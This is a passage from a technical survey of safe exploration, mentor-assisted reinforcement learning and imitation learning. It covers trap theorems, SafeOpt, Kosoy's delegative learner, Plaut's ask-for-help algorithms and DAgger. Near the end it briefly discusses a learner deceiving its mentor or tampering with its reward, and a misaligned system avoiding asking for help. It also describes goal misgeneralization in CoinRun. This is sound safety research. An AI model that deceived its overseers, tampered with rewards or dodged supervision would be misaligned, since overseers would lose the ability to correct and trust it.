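where h is the history so far, V(h) is the agent's expected future reward, with later rewards discounted, and V*(h) is the highest achievable. As with a count of bad steps, an agent in a trap can still meet this condition.

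Even this goal is dangerous, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their theorem covers agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. If the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose every recurring opportunity to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation because an agent with real power over its surroundings normally has some way to destroy itself, though they concede that the word wouldn't suit a chess program.

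The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to press a button but presses it only 50 times. Now consider a second environment, identical except that a 51st press brings maximum reward for ever. The agent never makes that press, so its experiences and behaviour are the same in both environments. It therefore passes up maximum reward for ever in the second environment and isn't asymptotically optimal there. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore press the button infinitely often. If each press has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 presses is at most about 0.005%.

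The agent's guarantee has to cover even the absurd environment with the lucky 51st press. A guarantee over a smaller class of environments might not require such exploration. The theorem also sets no time limit, so an agent might do useful work for a very long time before anything went wrong. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something.

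An agent can also decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, sometimes does this. Cohen and colleagues work through a simplified version. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and another try would lower the agent's expected value. An agent that stops exploring avoids further risk but may miss a better reward forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.

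### Ways around the two-world proof

Most regret bounds assume that there are no traps. The UCRL2 bound, for example, requires a finite diameter. Theorems for problems without states usually require bounded rewards, which limits the loss from any single action. Other theorems assume resets, or measure each episode's regret from the state the learner has reached, which leaves out the lasting effects of earlier errors.

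Kosoy points out that algorithms with sublinear regret in this forgiving sense, over sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is acceptable if fatal mistakes in training do little harm, but not for surgery or controlling a spacecraft, unless a simulator is accurate enough to train in. Without such a simulator, the learner needs prior knowledge of the environment or help from someone who has it. Kosoy argues that for any task people can already do, the knowledge exists and the difficulty is transferring it to the algorithm.

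### A world without traps that takes millennia to learn

Even if every error is recoverable, a learner may not learn anything useful in time. In an example from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an agent has to guess a password, typing one bit per step. The right password leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent stays there. A wrong one sends the agent back to the start with no reward and no hint about which bits were wrong.

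An agent that knows the 64-bit password can get from any state to any other in fewer than 130 steps, but one that doesn't needs about 2^63 attempts on average, each taking 64 steps. At a billion steps a second, this would take nearly 19,000 years.

Describing this environment takes only the 64 bits of the password and a few simple rules. The example rules out a regret bound that grows moderately with the length of an environment's description and with its diameter. It is consistent with the UCRL2 bound, which grows with the number of states, because the environment has 2^64 states.

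Kosoy's proposed repair is to treat the password as bad luck instead of something the agent should have learned. She divides the description of an environment into P bits of structure and R bits of randomness, and hopes for a bound of roughly the form

P^α · 2^(ηR) · τ^β · T^γ,

where τ is the diameter, α, β, γ and η are constants, and γ is below 1. Regret could then grow exponentially with the random bits but not with the structured ones. In 2023 she listed this as a direction for research.

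### SafeOpt, step by step

A little prior knowledge can be enough for safe exploration. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm that needs at least one option already known to be safe and a limit on how much outcomes can differ between similar options. One intended use is choosing electrical stimulation settings for patients with spinal injuries, for whom a bad setting can be painful.

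Let f(x) be the true quality of option x, and let h be the lowest acceptable quality. Each trial reveals f(x) plus some random noise. SafeOpt must find a good option while trying only options with f(x) ≥ h. It assumes that f is *Lipschitz*, meaning that f changes by at most L per unit of distance between options. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a set of options that people already know to be safe.
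2. For every option x, use the results so far to calculate a confidence interval for f(x), from a lower limit ℓ(x) to an upper limit u(x). SafeOpt does this with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of smooth functions that is more certain about options close to those already tried.
3. Add an option x′ to the safe set if some safe option x satisfies ℓ(x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h. Then x′ is acceptable even if f(x) is at its lower limit and f falls as steeply as possible between x and x′.
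4. Within the safe set, find the options that might be the best, and those that could certify new options as safe if they turned out well.
5. Try whichever of these has the widest confidence interval, then return to step 2.

Suppose that the safety threshold h is 0.5 and that quality changes by at most 0.1 per unit of stimulation strength. If the lower limit on quality at strength 5 is 0.8, every strength from 2 to 8 is safe. If trials at strength 8 then give a lower limit of 0.7, the safe range extends to 10. But if strengths 12 to 14 are harmful, SafeOpt can never certify strength 18 as safe, even if it is the best strength.

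The theorem therefore compares SafeOpt with the best option it could reach safely. With probability at least 1 − δ, every option it tries is safe, and from trial t onwards its recommendation is within ε of that best reachable option, where t is the smallest number that satisfies

t / (β_t γ_t) ≥ C(R + 1)/ε².

Here R is the number of reachable options, γ_t is the most information that t trials can provide about f, β_t sets the width of the confidence intervals, and C depends on the noise.

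Besides L, someone must supply a bound B on how complicated f can be, as measured by the Gaussian process. If f drops more sharply than L and B allow, SafeOpt can certify a harmful option as safe. The assumption that f has no such drops is more plausible for stimulation strengths than for computer commands, where changing one character can turn a harmless command into one that deletes everything.

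The proof also uses very wide intervals, which extend √β_t standard deviations on either side of the estimate, with β_t = 2B + 300γ_t · ln³(t/δ). At trial 1,000, with δ = 0.05 and γ_t at least 1, √β_t is more than 500. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that overly cautious intervals slow the algorithm considerably.

SafeOpt was tested on records of 351 stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, and on film ratings, where "safe" meant at least the average rating. For one user, starting from *Return of the Jedi*, a standard optimistic algorithm recommended a film below the threshold, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, by its fourth attempt. SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all above the threshold. SafeOpt did make unsafe recommendations on these real datasets, but very rarely. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied the algorithm to the control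 settings of small drones, starting from one safe setting.

### Keeping a route back

In SafeOpt's setting, trying one option doesn't affect later ones, but in a Markov decision process, an action that is harmless in itself can lead to a state with no safe way out. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore call an exploration policy safe if the agent, when recalled at a random time, can return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, such as 99%. They compare this with a novice pilot who keeps a model helicopter low enough to land safely at any moment.

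The agent must also know how to get home. If it reaches a fork where one road leads home and the other into a ditch, and it doesn't know which is which, it can't rely on getting home even though a way exists. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that succeeds with high enough probability under the agent's beliefs about its environment.

Deciding whether such an exploration policy exists is NP-hard in general, so they solve a stricter problem. Their program averages the transition probabilities over the agent's beliefs and subtracts a penalty wherever those beliefs are uncertain, which gives a lower bound on the chance of getting home. It calculates the best return policy from each state, then looks for the best exploration policy whose lower bound is high enough. This takes little more computation than planning in a known MDP, and it worked on grids of up to 50 by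 100 squares. Because the condition is stricter, the program may reject some safe ways of exploring.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses confidence intervals like SafeOpt's and also requires the agent to keep a route back. In a simulation, a rover using this method explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach around a crater. A version that didn't plan for its return soon got stuck in a place with no safe path to its next target.

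Moldovan and Abbeel's second step is a *constrained MDP*, in which the learner must maximise expected reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes how algorithms for constrained MDPs generally avoid breaking the constraint while they learn. The algorithms start with a safe fallback policy whose cost is below the limit by a known amount, and assume that no policy can exceed the limit by more than a fixed amount. If the limit is 0.1, the fallback costs 0.05 and no policy costs more than 1, the learner can follow an untested policy 5% of the time, because 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975. But if a cost of 1 means a death, the untested policy could kill every patient it treats without breaking the constraint.

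Research in 2026 extended these methods, mostly with conditions of the same kind. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) requires every policy tried to remain safe indefinitely, so stopping the experiment just before a collision doesn't count. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a finite sample of models of how a robot might respond and require the robot's behaviour to be safe in all of them. Under regularity conditions, they prove that the robot stays safe throughout learning with high probability and finds a near-optimal policy after a limited amount of data. They also tested the method on real robots.

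*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, its learner never breaks the constraints after an initial estimation phase. During that phase, it limits only the total violation, so the guarantee is useful only if people can tolerate early errors. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trains a system using people's judgements of its behaviour and limits each update so that no constraint loses more than half of the safety margin that the data support. Over T updates, all the policies it runs meet the constraints with probability at least 1 − Tδ. For that probability to be at least 99% over 1,000 updates, δ must be no more than 0.00001.

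### Abstaining without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut study a learner that cannot ask for help but can always abstain. In each round it receives an input, described by n numbers, and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Committing is better than abstaining on the most typical input, and other inputs are more unfamiliar the farther they are from it. As with SafeOpt, the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. When the learner abstains, it gets no information about the reward for committing.

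Standard algorithms for such problems start by trying each action once. Liaw and Plaut prove that always committing in the first round can make expected regret infinite if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough.

The paper's algorithm defines a trusted region of radius ln T around the typical input and divides it into small boxes. It abstains on every input outside the region. Inside, it commits unless the results from that box show that committing is harmful. It therefore makes some mistakes by design, but the smoothness assumption limits the harm from each to roughly L · ln T, which is small compared with T.

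If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · q,

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and q is the probability that an input is at least ln T away from the typical one. Because q goes to zero as T grows, the regret is sublinear. A learner that always abstained would have a regret of at most T, and the bound can take a very long time to improve on that. With one number per input and the constants set to 1, the first term falls below T only after about 24 million rounds. With ten numbers per input, it takes about 10^390 rounds.

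The guarantee fails if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose all the inputs are at distance T from the typical input, and consider two worlds. Committing always earns 1 in the first world and 1 − LT, a huge loss, in the second. Both worlds are consistent with the smoothness assumption and the good result on the typical input. A learner that never commits loses T in the first world, and one that commits even once loses at least LT − 1 in the second. The problem of the two drugs recurs here because the smoothness assumption provides useful information only near familiar inputs.

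Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that real inputs may drift over time, and that the algorithm needs to know L and the amount of noise. Their model has no states and therefore no traps, and any single loss becomes negligible if T is large enough. The model also requires an option that is always safe. A program that screens loan applications can leave a case undecided, but a self-driving car at full speed on a motorway can't simply do nothing.

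## Learners that ask a mentor before risky actions

A program that cannot safely do nothing may still be able to hand a decision to a *mentor*, a human or trusted policy that knows the dangers. In the two-drug example, the program could find out which drug was harmful only by giving it to the patient. If a doctor who already knows makes the first choice, the program learns the answer by watching, and the patient is not harmed.

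A learner that asked about every action would leave all the work to the mentor. Kosoy, and later Plaut and colleagues, proved that a learner can ask on a shrinking share of steps and still have sublinear regret, even in an environment with traps and no resets.

### Delegation as an extra action

In delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy gives the learner an extra action, which is to delegate to a mentor (she says "advisor"). The mentor then picks an ordinary action, which affects the environment exactly as if the learner had taken it. The learner sees the mentor's action and the next state.

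The learner starts with N equally probable hypotheses. Each describes how the environment responds to actions and how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. One of the hypotheses must be true. Under every hypothesis, the mentor must never enter a trap and must have a probability above ε of taking an optimal action in every state.

The algorithm is a form of posterior sampling:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and adopt its optimal policy for an interval of fixed length.
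2. Before each action, compare it with every surviving hypothesis. If the mentor might take this action under all of them, take it. If there is even one under which the mentor never would, delegate.
3. Update the probabilities using the new state and, after a delegation, the mentor's action.
4. Discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis in use, take any action that passes the check in step 2 until the interval ends, and delegate when there is none.

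Suppose the learner draws World 1, in which A is the right drug. In World 2 the mentor would never give A, so the learner delegates the choice to the mentor. The mentor gives A. This rules out World 2, so the learner needs no more help.

As long as the learner has not discarded the true hypothesis, the check keeps it out of traps, because it only passes actions the real mentor might take. Without step 4, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could make the learner delegate again and again. But this step may also discard the true hypothesis, in which case the proof no longer guarantees that the learner avoids traps. Averaged over the hypotheses, the probability of discarding the true one is at most η(N − 1), or 9% with ten hypotheses and η = 0.01.

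The learner delegates only when its hypotheses differ about the mentor, or when it knows too little to be sure of any action, so each delegation provides evidence. Kosoy shows that each delegation yields expected information of at least order ηε. The initial uncertainty over N hypotheses is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε), however long the learner runs. With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, this is about 4,600, ignoring constants. Lowering η to 0.001 would cut the risk of discarding the true hypothesis to 0.9% but raise the number of delegations to about 46,000.

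### The price of more hypotheses

Rewards in this setting are discounted, so a reward n steps ahead counts only γ^n as much as one now. If α = 1 − γ, the learner in effect plans over a horizon of 1/α steps. Kosoy proves that

regret is of order α^(−3/4), and the number of delegations is of order α^(−1/4).

For an effective horizon of 10^8 steps, α is 10^(−8). If all other factors were 1, regret would be about a million, or 1% of the maximum possible reward, and the learner would delegate about 100 times.

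The other factors are not close to 1, however. The full bound on average regret is

C · [N^6 · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1) · α]^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions, t is roughly how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable mistake can cost, and C is a constant that the paper doesn't calculate. Take ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.05 and t = 10, and suppose that C is 1. At a horizon of 10^8 the bound is about 1.7, which is vacuous because average regret cannot exceed 1. It falls to 0.1 at a horizon of about 8 × 10^12 steps. With 1,000 hypotheses, this takes about 2 × 10^25 steps. Ten independent yes-or-no questions about an environment are enough to produce 1,024 hypotheses.

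Much of this growth comes from requiring a guarantee for each hypothesis separately. The proof bounds the average regret over all N hypotheses, then multiplies by N to cover the worst one. If a bound on the average is enough, the learner needs about 2 × 10^13 steps for 1,000 hypotheses. The learner must also know the optimal policy for every hypothesis, and someone must set η and the interval length in advance for a particular horizon.

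Kosoy reached these assumptions by weakening earlier ones. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* describes a previous version in which only the mentor could see the reward, and the mentor's most likely action always had to be optimal. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she explains that she starts with as many simplifying assumptions as she needs, as long as some of the core difficulty remains, and then relaxes them. Her later proposals assume even less about the human.

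### Situations that never recur exactly

Plaut and colleagues know of only two earlier regret guarantees on reward that use a mentor and allow traps: Kosoy's and one that Maillard and others published in 2019. Both assume a finite number of states, so a learner with enough time could ask the mentor about every state. Plaut and colleagues also say that both bounds grow in proportion to the number of states, but Kosoy's formula contains the number of hypotheses instead.

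Their own learner faces infinitely many possible states, each described by n numbers, and may never see the same one twice. It starts with a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and learns only from what the mentor does when it asks. To use an answer again, it must be able to apply it to similar states. The assumption that makes this possible is *local generalization*:

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · distance(s, s′).

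Here π is the mentor's policy, and μ(s, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s. If the learner is in state s and copies what the mentor did in state s′, the inequality limits how much this can raise the probability of catastrophe compared with what the mentor would do in s.

For example, a spot 3 mm wide on an X-ray probably carries about the same cancer risk as one of 3.1 mm. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, the numbers describing the state would have to place the two spots far apart. The learner doesn't need to know L or construct such a description, but it must be able to measure how far the current state is from the nearest relevant state it has stored. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, shows that without local generalization, no learner can guarantee that it will avoid catastrophe,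 even if the class of policies has a finite VC dimension.

### Why the total risk has to shrink

Sublinear regret is too weak a target when the aim is to avoid catastrophe. Suppose a learner adds 1/√T to the risk of catastrophe on each of T steps. The total added risk is √T, which is sublinear. But if T is 10,000, the learner adds 1% on each step, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe on every step is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^(−44).

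Plaut and colleagues therefore require *subconstant* regret, meaning that the total added risk over a run of length T must go to zero as T grows. The total never falls during a run, but the learner can know T in advance and be more careful when T is larger.

Their proof builds the learner through three *reductions*, each of which uses a solution to one problem to solve a harder one:

1. **Asking less often.** Start with a learner like Hedge, whose experts are policies and which finds out what the mentor would have done after every step. The mentor's policy is in the class, so the learner mispredicts the mentor only about d ln T times, where d is the VC dimension. If it instead asks on k randomly chosen steps out of T, it makes about T/k times as many mistakes.
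2. **Avoiding catastrophe.** Before taking an action, the learner looks for a stored state within a distance r in which the mentor took the same action. If it finds one, it goes ahead. If not, it asks, copies the mentor and stores the state. Each mistake can now add at most L · r to the risk.
3. **Earning reward.** A catastrophe can cost at most the reward of all T steps, so regret is at most about T times the total added risk.

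The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. Because the learner never observes rewards or catastrophes, the limit on added risk holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The proof therefore chooses definitions that measure how far the learner's path departs from the mentor's.

Plaut and colleagues balance these effects by setting k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and r to T^(−1/(n+1)). If each state is a single number (n = 1), and ignoring constants and logarithms, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives k = 1,000 and r = 0.01. The learner then makes about 10 mistakes, each adding at most 0.01 to the risk, for a total of at most 0.1. With a horizon of 100 million steps, it makes about 100 mistakes, but r is 0.0001, so the maximum total falls to 0.01.

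### The theorem and its cost in many dimensions

The main theorem of Plaut and colleagues compares the learner with the mentor, with each following its own path from the same starting point. The learner's regret is at most of order

L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d ln T + 1/σ).

The number of requests grows with the same power of T. The parameter σ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the next state is harder to predict. This condition excludes the adversary from the cut-off example, which always presents the midpoint. Another version of the theorem allows such adversaries but needs a stricter limit on the class of policies.

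Regret and requests are therefore both sublinear, but their averages fall extremely slowly when each state is described by many numbers. With n = 10 numbers per state, the exponent is 21/22, so the average regret is of order 1/T^(1/22). Ignoring constants, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 10^22 steps, or more than 300,000 years at a billion steps a second, and the learner would still ask for help on about one step in ten. With a horizon of a million steps, it would ask on about half of them.

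The learner makes so many requests because its stored states have to cover the space of situations. At a horizon of 10^22, r is 0.01, and covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 at that spacing requires on the order of 10^20 states. The number of requests also depends on how widely the situations vary. Doubling their spread in ten dimensions multiplies that part of the bound by 1,024.

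Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that a learner could start from records of the mentor's past decisions, so that it would not have to cover the whole space by asking. A hospital with millions of treatment records might do this, but the current theorem assumes a learner that starts without any records.

### Outdoing the mentor or matching it

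Only Kosoy's result guarantees that the learner performs better than the mentor. If ten treatments are harmless and the mentor picks among them at random, all ten pass Kosoy's check, so the learner can try each and settle on the best. The learner uses the mentor's behaviour to identify permissible actions and the reward to choose among them.

The learner that Plaut and colleagues describe receives no rewards, so it would have no reason to prefer any of the ten treatments over the mentor's choice. But the theorem holds even if the mentor is sometimes unsafe or never acts optimally, though the learner may then do no better than the mentor.

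The two guarantees also require different prior knowledge. Kosoy's requires a short list of complete descriptions of the environment and the mentor, one of which is exactly right. Such a list is plausible for a machine with a few possible faults, but much harder to imagine for a hospital or a software company. The other guarantee requires a class of policies and a measure of similarity between situations, which may be easier to supply in those cases. However, the measure has to be reliable, and experiments show that this can be difficult to achieve.

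### Recognising unfamiliar situations

In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that asking for help is sometimes the only way to resolve an ambiguity. If a robot learned to make coffee only on counters without vases, its training data is consistent with breaking a vase being good, bad or neutral. The robot can't determine which is right by thinking more about the same data.

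Experiments with the video game CoinRun test whether a program can notice such an ambiguity. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the program learned to reach it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the program avoided every obstacle, passed the coin and went to the right wall.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested a trained program that asked an expert program for its next move whenever it gave its own preferred action an unusually low probability compared with training. Asking always worked better than never asking, even when the program asked very rarely. However, it often asked only after it had made its mistake, which would be too late if the mistake were fatal.

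In a follow-up study that Plaut describes, the expert took over for the rest of the level after the first request. One of the two best methods again used the probability of the preferred action to decide when to ask. The other asked at random, with the same probability on every step, which worked because a program that had missed the coin spent longer in the level and so had more chances to ask. Plaut notes that random asking succeeds only because reaching the wrong goal does no harm in CoinRun. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut suggests that a small yellow coin in a new place is a subtler change than those detectors usually have to detect.

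Results with language models are more promising. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions from five datasets. In models trained for chat, the probability of the chosen answer was a poor estimate of how often that answer was right. But it was generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and it separated the two better in more capable models.

In another experiment, 12 language models attempted 144 tasks that involved using software tools. Telling them when to quit because of a risk raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their average helpfulness score by 0.03. Merely mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut notes that a general reminder to be safe might have had the same effect, since the experiment didn't include one for comparison. Another language model assigned the scores, so the results depend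 on its judgement.

None of these signals is the exact distance that the theorem requires. Plaut and colleagues compare that requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. Near misses are also a problem, because two cars that pass within centimetres of each other are in almost the same position as two cars that collide. A distance measure that treats these situations as similar either violates local generalization or requires a very large L, and the regret bound grows in proportion to L.

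Kosoy's learner doesn't need a distance measure, because it detects danger when its hypotheses disagree. But if none of its hypotheses is true, the ones it hasn't ruled out may all agree on a fatal action, and the learner will take that action without asking the mentor.

### Reaching the mentor in time

Both algorithms assume that the mentor can act at any step. If a machine makes ten decisions a second, 10^8 steps take 116 days, and the earlier estimate of 4,600 delegations comes to only about 40 a day. But the mentor would have to respond to each request within a tenth of a second, without knowing when the next one would come. Plaut suggests that a program should act cautiously until help arrives, which again requires a safe way to wait.

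Mentors may also be scarce. Liaw and Plaut cite cost and impracticality at scale as reasons to study learners that abstain instead. In his agenda, Plaut replies that nobody should use AI for high-stakes work without being able to supervise it at least partly, though he concedes that commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway. He also argues that supervision scales better when people wait for systems to ask for help than when they look for problems themselves, since one person might then oversee many systems. This advantage is lost if the systems don't notice when they need help.

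### Manipulated and mistaken mentors

A learner with a reward to maximise might gain by deceiving its mentor or tampering with the reward signal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Kosoy's work in *New paper* (2019), which describes how delegation can prevent this. If tampering counts as a trap and the mentor never causes it, the learner never will either. Another variant lets the learner prevent catastrophes that the mentor could not prevent alone. MIRI acknowledges that the models still make many unrealistic assumptions.

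One assumption behind the guarantee is that the mentor acts safely in every state, including states that only the learner would create. A coding agent might consult a programmer halfway through a large, unfamiliar change, and the programmer may not see that the next step would delete a customer's data. If the agent's earlier choices created that situation, the guarantee can fail even if the programmer is careful and honest.

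Another objection is that a misaligned system would avoid asking for help. Plaut agrees that it probably would, but he intends his approach for use in training, not for catching such systems after deployment. He wants training to produce systems that are uncertain about their true objective and therefore have a reason to ask. The theorems don't show that training will achieve this, because they cover an algorithm that already has the rule for asking built in.

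Mentors can also mislead a learner by being wrong. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) reports simulations in which posterior-sampling learners used data from faulty experts. Data from an expert who chose no better than at random did not help the learner. When an adversarial expert rarely showed the optimal outcome, the learner inferred the wrong environment, and its regret rose above that of a learner with no expert data.

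Even a mentor's very rare mistakes matter for Kosoy's algorithm, because its safety check depends on whether the mentor might ever take an action, not on how often. Suppose that, under every hypothesis, the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a fatal drug by mistake. The drug then passes the check, and if the learner draws a hypothesis in which the drug is the best treatment, it will give the drug straight away. Kosoy's theorem excludes this case by requiring the probability of such a mistake to be exactly zero. A learner working with a fallible human would need to copy how often the mentor takes each action, as well as which actions the mentor takes.

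## Imitating a human with bounded risk

A learner can also try to act exactly as its mentor would. Such an imitator has no reward to exploit, but small copying errors can lead it into situations where nobody has shown it what to do.

### How copying errors compound

The standard method, *behaviour cloning*, records the states a mentor meets and the actions the mentor takes, then trains a policy to predict the action from the state. Suppose that the trained policy errs with probability ε in the states the mentor visits, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from an earlier result by two of them. Over T steps,

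policy's expected cost ≤ mentor's expected cost + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the T steps at which the policy can make its first error. The other comes from the steps after that error, which may all go wrong because the policy is now in states its training data did not cover.

In some problems the total error does grow this fast. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a policy predicts a sequence, and each correct answer depends on the one before. Given the correct previous answer, the policy is wrong 0.1% of the time. In use, it is given its own previous answer instead, so one mistake makes every later answer wrong until a second mistake cancels it. On average it gives about 5 wrong answers in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000. If errors did not compound, it would give 0.1 and 1.

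### Labels for the learner's own mistakes

The solution that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the mentor doing the task, and train a policy on the records.
2. Run that policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the mentor what to do in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, then return to step 2.

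At the end, keep the policy that does best in fresh trials.

This turns imitation into a no-regret problem. In round i, the loss of any policy π is its error rate on the states that the current policy, π_i, visits. Training on all the data so far means choosing the policy that would have done best in the past rounds, and for suitable loss functions this is a no-regret method. After N rounds,

average loss of π_1, …, π_N ≤ ε_N + (regret bound)/N,

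where ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. Each π_i has been scored on the states that it caused itself, so at least one of these policies has an error rate no higher than the right-hand side on its own states.

After enough rounds, that policy's expected cost exceeds the mentor's by at most uTε_N plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the mentor takes over straight afterwards. With T = 1,000, an error rate of 0.1% and u = 5, the main term is 5, whereas T²ε is 1,000. But if one action can do permanent damage, u can be as large as T, which makes the main term as large as T²ε. DAgger also lets half-trained policies make mistakes, so it needs an environment that can restart.

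Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game whose track floats in space. Cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. Its mentor, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the records had no examples of getting free. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), DAgger is now a standard method for reducing compounding errors.

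### When cloning alone is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning can do much better than T²ε suggests. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is ln(1/p) if the policy gave probability p to the mentor's action. Over a run, these losses add up to ln(1/P), where P is the probability the policy gave to all the mentor's actions together, so minimising the total fits whole runs instead of separate steps.

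If the mentor is deterministic, the imitator and the mentor follow the same path until they first disagree. The probability that they disagree somewhere in a run is therefore the same whichever of them is acting. Errors after the first disagreement don't raise this probability, and the regret is at most this probability times R, the largest total reward in a run. With n recorded runs and a class of |Π| policies, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

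regret ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

For 2^100 policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.001, about 62,000 runs keep the regret below 0.01, whether a run has ten steps or a million.

The T²ε bound is still true, but the older analysis kept ε fixed as runs got longer. If a policy disagrees with the mentor once in a fraction q of runs and never in the rest, then ε is q/T and T²ε is only qT.

If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T, so regret grows in proportion to T. Foster and colleagues prove that in general no algorithm can improve on this rate, even if it can query the mentor as DAgger does. DAgger can still help with some classes, such as those that use a separate policy for each step.

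The result has three main conditions. The class must contain the mentor's policy, the imitator must use the same network at every step (otherwise ln|Π| grows with T), and the mentor must be deterministic. If the mentor acts partly at random, the regret falls only as 1/√n, and when R = T the number of runs needed can grow as T².

Later papers examine what happens when such conditions fail. A language model trained to predict the next token clones the behaviour of the people who wrote its training text, and no model in its class is likely to match them exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that training with the logarithmic loss can then multiply the unavoidable error by a factor of order T. Every objective that adds up losses token by token has this problem in the worst case, even if the learner can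 query the mentor. Other methods avoid it in principle but take too much computation. In experiments with simulated robots, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the shortfall from cloning depended strongly on the horizon, and the shortfall from DAgger less so. The paper suggests that the underlying problem was the lack of a suitable policy in the class, not a shortage of data.

The argument about the first disagreement also fails when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, because an imitator almost never matches an angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error can grow exponentially with T for any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from the mentor's records. This can happen even in a machine that damps small disturbances by itself. Their proof uses two machines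 that cannot be told apart using the records, and shows that any policy that imitates the mentor well on the recorded states destabilises one of them. Records that cover a wider range of states can help, and so can committing to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that predicting actions from earlier states reduces compounding just as much.

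A mentor may also make random slips that the imitator should not copy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a mentor that slips with probability η at each of T steps. To match the mentor's performance without the slips, the number of runs that cloning needs grows as (1 − η)^(−T). With 5% slips and 200 steps, that is a factor of about 28,500, because only one run in 28,500 is free of slips. If the learner can ask the same unreliable mentor about states it reached itself, the number of runs grows only as T². This resembles *on-policy distillation*, in which one language model produces outputs and learns from another's judgement of them. In tests on arithmetic and school mathematics problems, the method derived from this theory clearly beat cloning when the teacher was noisy and roughly equalled it otherwise.

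### An imitator for worlds that never restart

All these guarantees assume many separate runs. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, consider worlds that never restart, giving the example of a sales representative whose relationship with a client cannot begin again after a mistake. Their imitator starts with a list of models of the mentor, each with a prior weight. A model gives the probability of every action after every possible history. At each step, the imitator does the following:

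1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the mentor chose.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
3. For each action, take the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
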